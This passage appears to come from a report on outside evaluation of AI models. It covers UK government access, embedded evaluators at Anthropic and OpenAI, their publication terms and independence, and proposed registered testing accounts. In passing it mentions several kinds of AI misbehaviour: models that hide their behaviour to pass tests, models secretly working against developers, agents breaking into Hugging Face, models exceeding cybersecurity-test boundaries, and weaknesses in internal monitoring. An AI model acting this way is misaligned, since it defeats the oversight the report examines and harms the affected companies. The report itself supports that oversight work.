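The restriction seems to have been short. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, then said that the institute was testing the latest models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His announcement named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't list every model. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume its access is permanent.

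### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators can examine how a company trains a model and whether it keeps its safety commitments. A model that has learned to hide its behaviour might pass every test of the finished version. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should therefore also examine earlier versions, the rewards used in training and how the developer responded to warning signs.

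Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

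The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

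Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six embedded employees have Anthropic computers and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can draw public conclusions from evidence that the company can't safely publish.

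METR is in the highest of three evaluator tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with two of Anthropic's arrangements. It draws on Reuters, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and extracts from the announcements that TheZvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

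| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Approval needed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | After redaction |
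| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Some findings, but the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms let evaluators see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

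Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Even so, METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to what Altman promised than any of OpenAI's four agreements do.

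Publications so far don't show how much the closer access adds. In October and November, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had written similar reviews before the pledges. It also reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

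### How independent are they?

METR says it does not accept payment for this work, though companies supply the access and tokens it needs. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR is funded by donations and had raised $71 million in six months by August. Some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its links to people and investors associated with Anthropic. Such links are hard to avoid because few people learn how to train the largest models outside these companies.

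A bigger problem is that evaluators need companies to invite them back. METR and Redwood faced this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Reuters reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions and comments removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they feared deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this fear had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

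Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the new evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the objection. The article also notes that METR and Redwood had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. More access would not have solved that problem without more people or time.

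Readers can judge a report better if it explains what the company removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. This tells readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions, though they have to trust METR on it.

### Changes that would help ordinary testers

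Most evaluators will never work inside a laboratory, so changes to ordinary accounts could help far more of them. Some of these changes already exist.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Higher limits on request | Exists, at the provider's discretion |
| Registered evaluation accounts with published entry rules | Proposal |
| Weaker safeguards for selected testers | Exists |
| An endpoint guaranteed free of altered sampling | Proposal |
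| Notice that another model answered | Exists in Anthropic's API |
| Appeal to the provider against suspension | Exists at OpenAI |
| Appeal to an independent body | Proposal |

A registered account would extend the 2024 idea of approving researchers in advance. The evaluator would tell the provider who she is, which subject she is testing, how many queries she needs and when she will send them, but she could keep the questions private. The provider would raise her limit for those dates, keep the model version fixed and tell its monitoring staff to expect the traffic. The account could also provide the separate access that Diao and colleagues recommend for large evaluators.

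A dishonest evaluator could still use her allowance to copy the model, so the provider would have to rely on knowing whom to hold responsible.

A dishonest provider could also give the evaluator better answers, because it would know which account was testing the model. The evaluator could check for this by having a colleague ask some of the same questions from an ordinary account. By Miller's formula, about 300 questions would usually reveal a difference of five percentage points, if the two accounts disagreed on 10% of them.

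Giving evaluators a model with weaker safeguards is much riskier than giving them a higher limit and unaltered answers, which are mostly what they need to test arithmetic or medical advice. Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some safeguards in 2025 to test each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, and OpenAI gives some outside testers similarly relaxed models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had seen models act beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Attackers can also steal testers' credentials, as they did earlier in 2026 with one of METR's API keys, though that key gave access only to public models.

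### What each arrangement would do for the invoice firm

The arrangements fail in different ways, and the ones that reveal most about a model admit the fewest people.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the tester sees | Freedom to publish | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | The provider sets the rules, and a court may interpret them | The ordinary product | Usually after reporting flaws privately | Few providers join, or they keep the power to suspend |
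| Vetted access | Provider | The product with fewer blocks in one field | Ordinary terms apply | It excludes other fields and people without credentials |
| Negotiated access | Provider, sometimes a government | Unreleased models, sometimes internal data | Depends on the agreement | Access is short, or a government blocks it |
| Embedded evaluation | Provider | Training records, staff and internal systems | With redactions, sometimes only with approval | The evaluator depends on the company's goodwill |
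| Registered account (proposed) | Provider or an outside body | The ordinary product, unaltered and with higher limits | Could be guaranteed | Distillers register, or the provider favours test accounts |

The firm that tested a model's arithmetic from ten accounts would get little from most of these options. Its purchasing test might not count as research under a safe harbour. If it did, the legal protection would add little, because a lawsuit was never likely, but the technical protection would give the firm a way to recover accounts suspended by mistake. Vetted access for security work would not cover a test involving invoices.

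The firm could read what the UK AI Security Institute or METR publishes, but both mostly study dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. An embedded evaluator could in principle check whether the provider secretly weakens the answers it gives some customers, which the firm can't do for itself. None of OpenAI's four agreements is meant to check for this.

A registered account would help the firm most. The firm could send all its questions from one account, and the provider would know why the firm was asking them. The ten employees wouldn't need to spread the test over a week, and nobody would mistake them for a coordinated campaign. But the provider would have only the firm's word that it wouldn't train a model on the answers.
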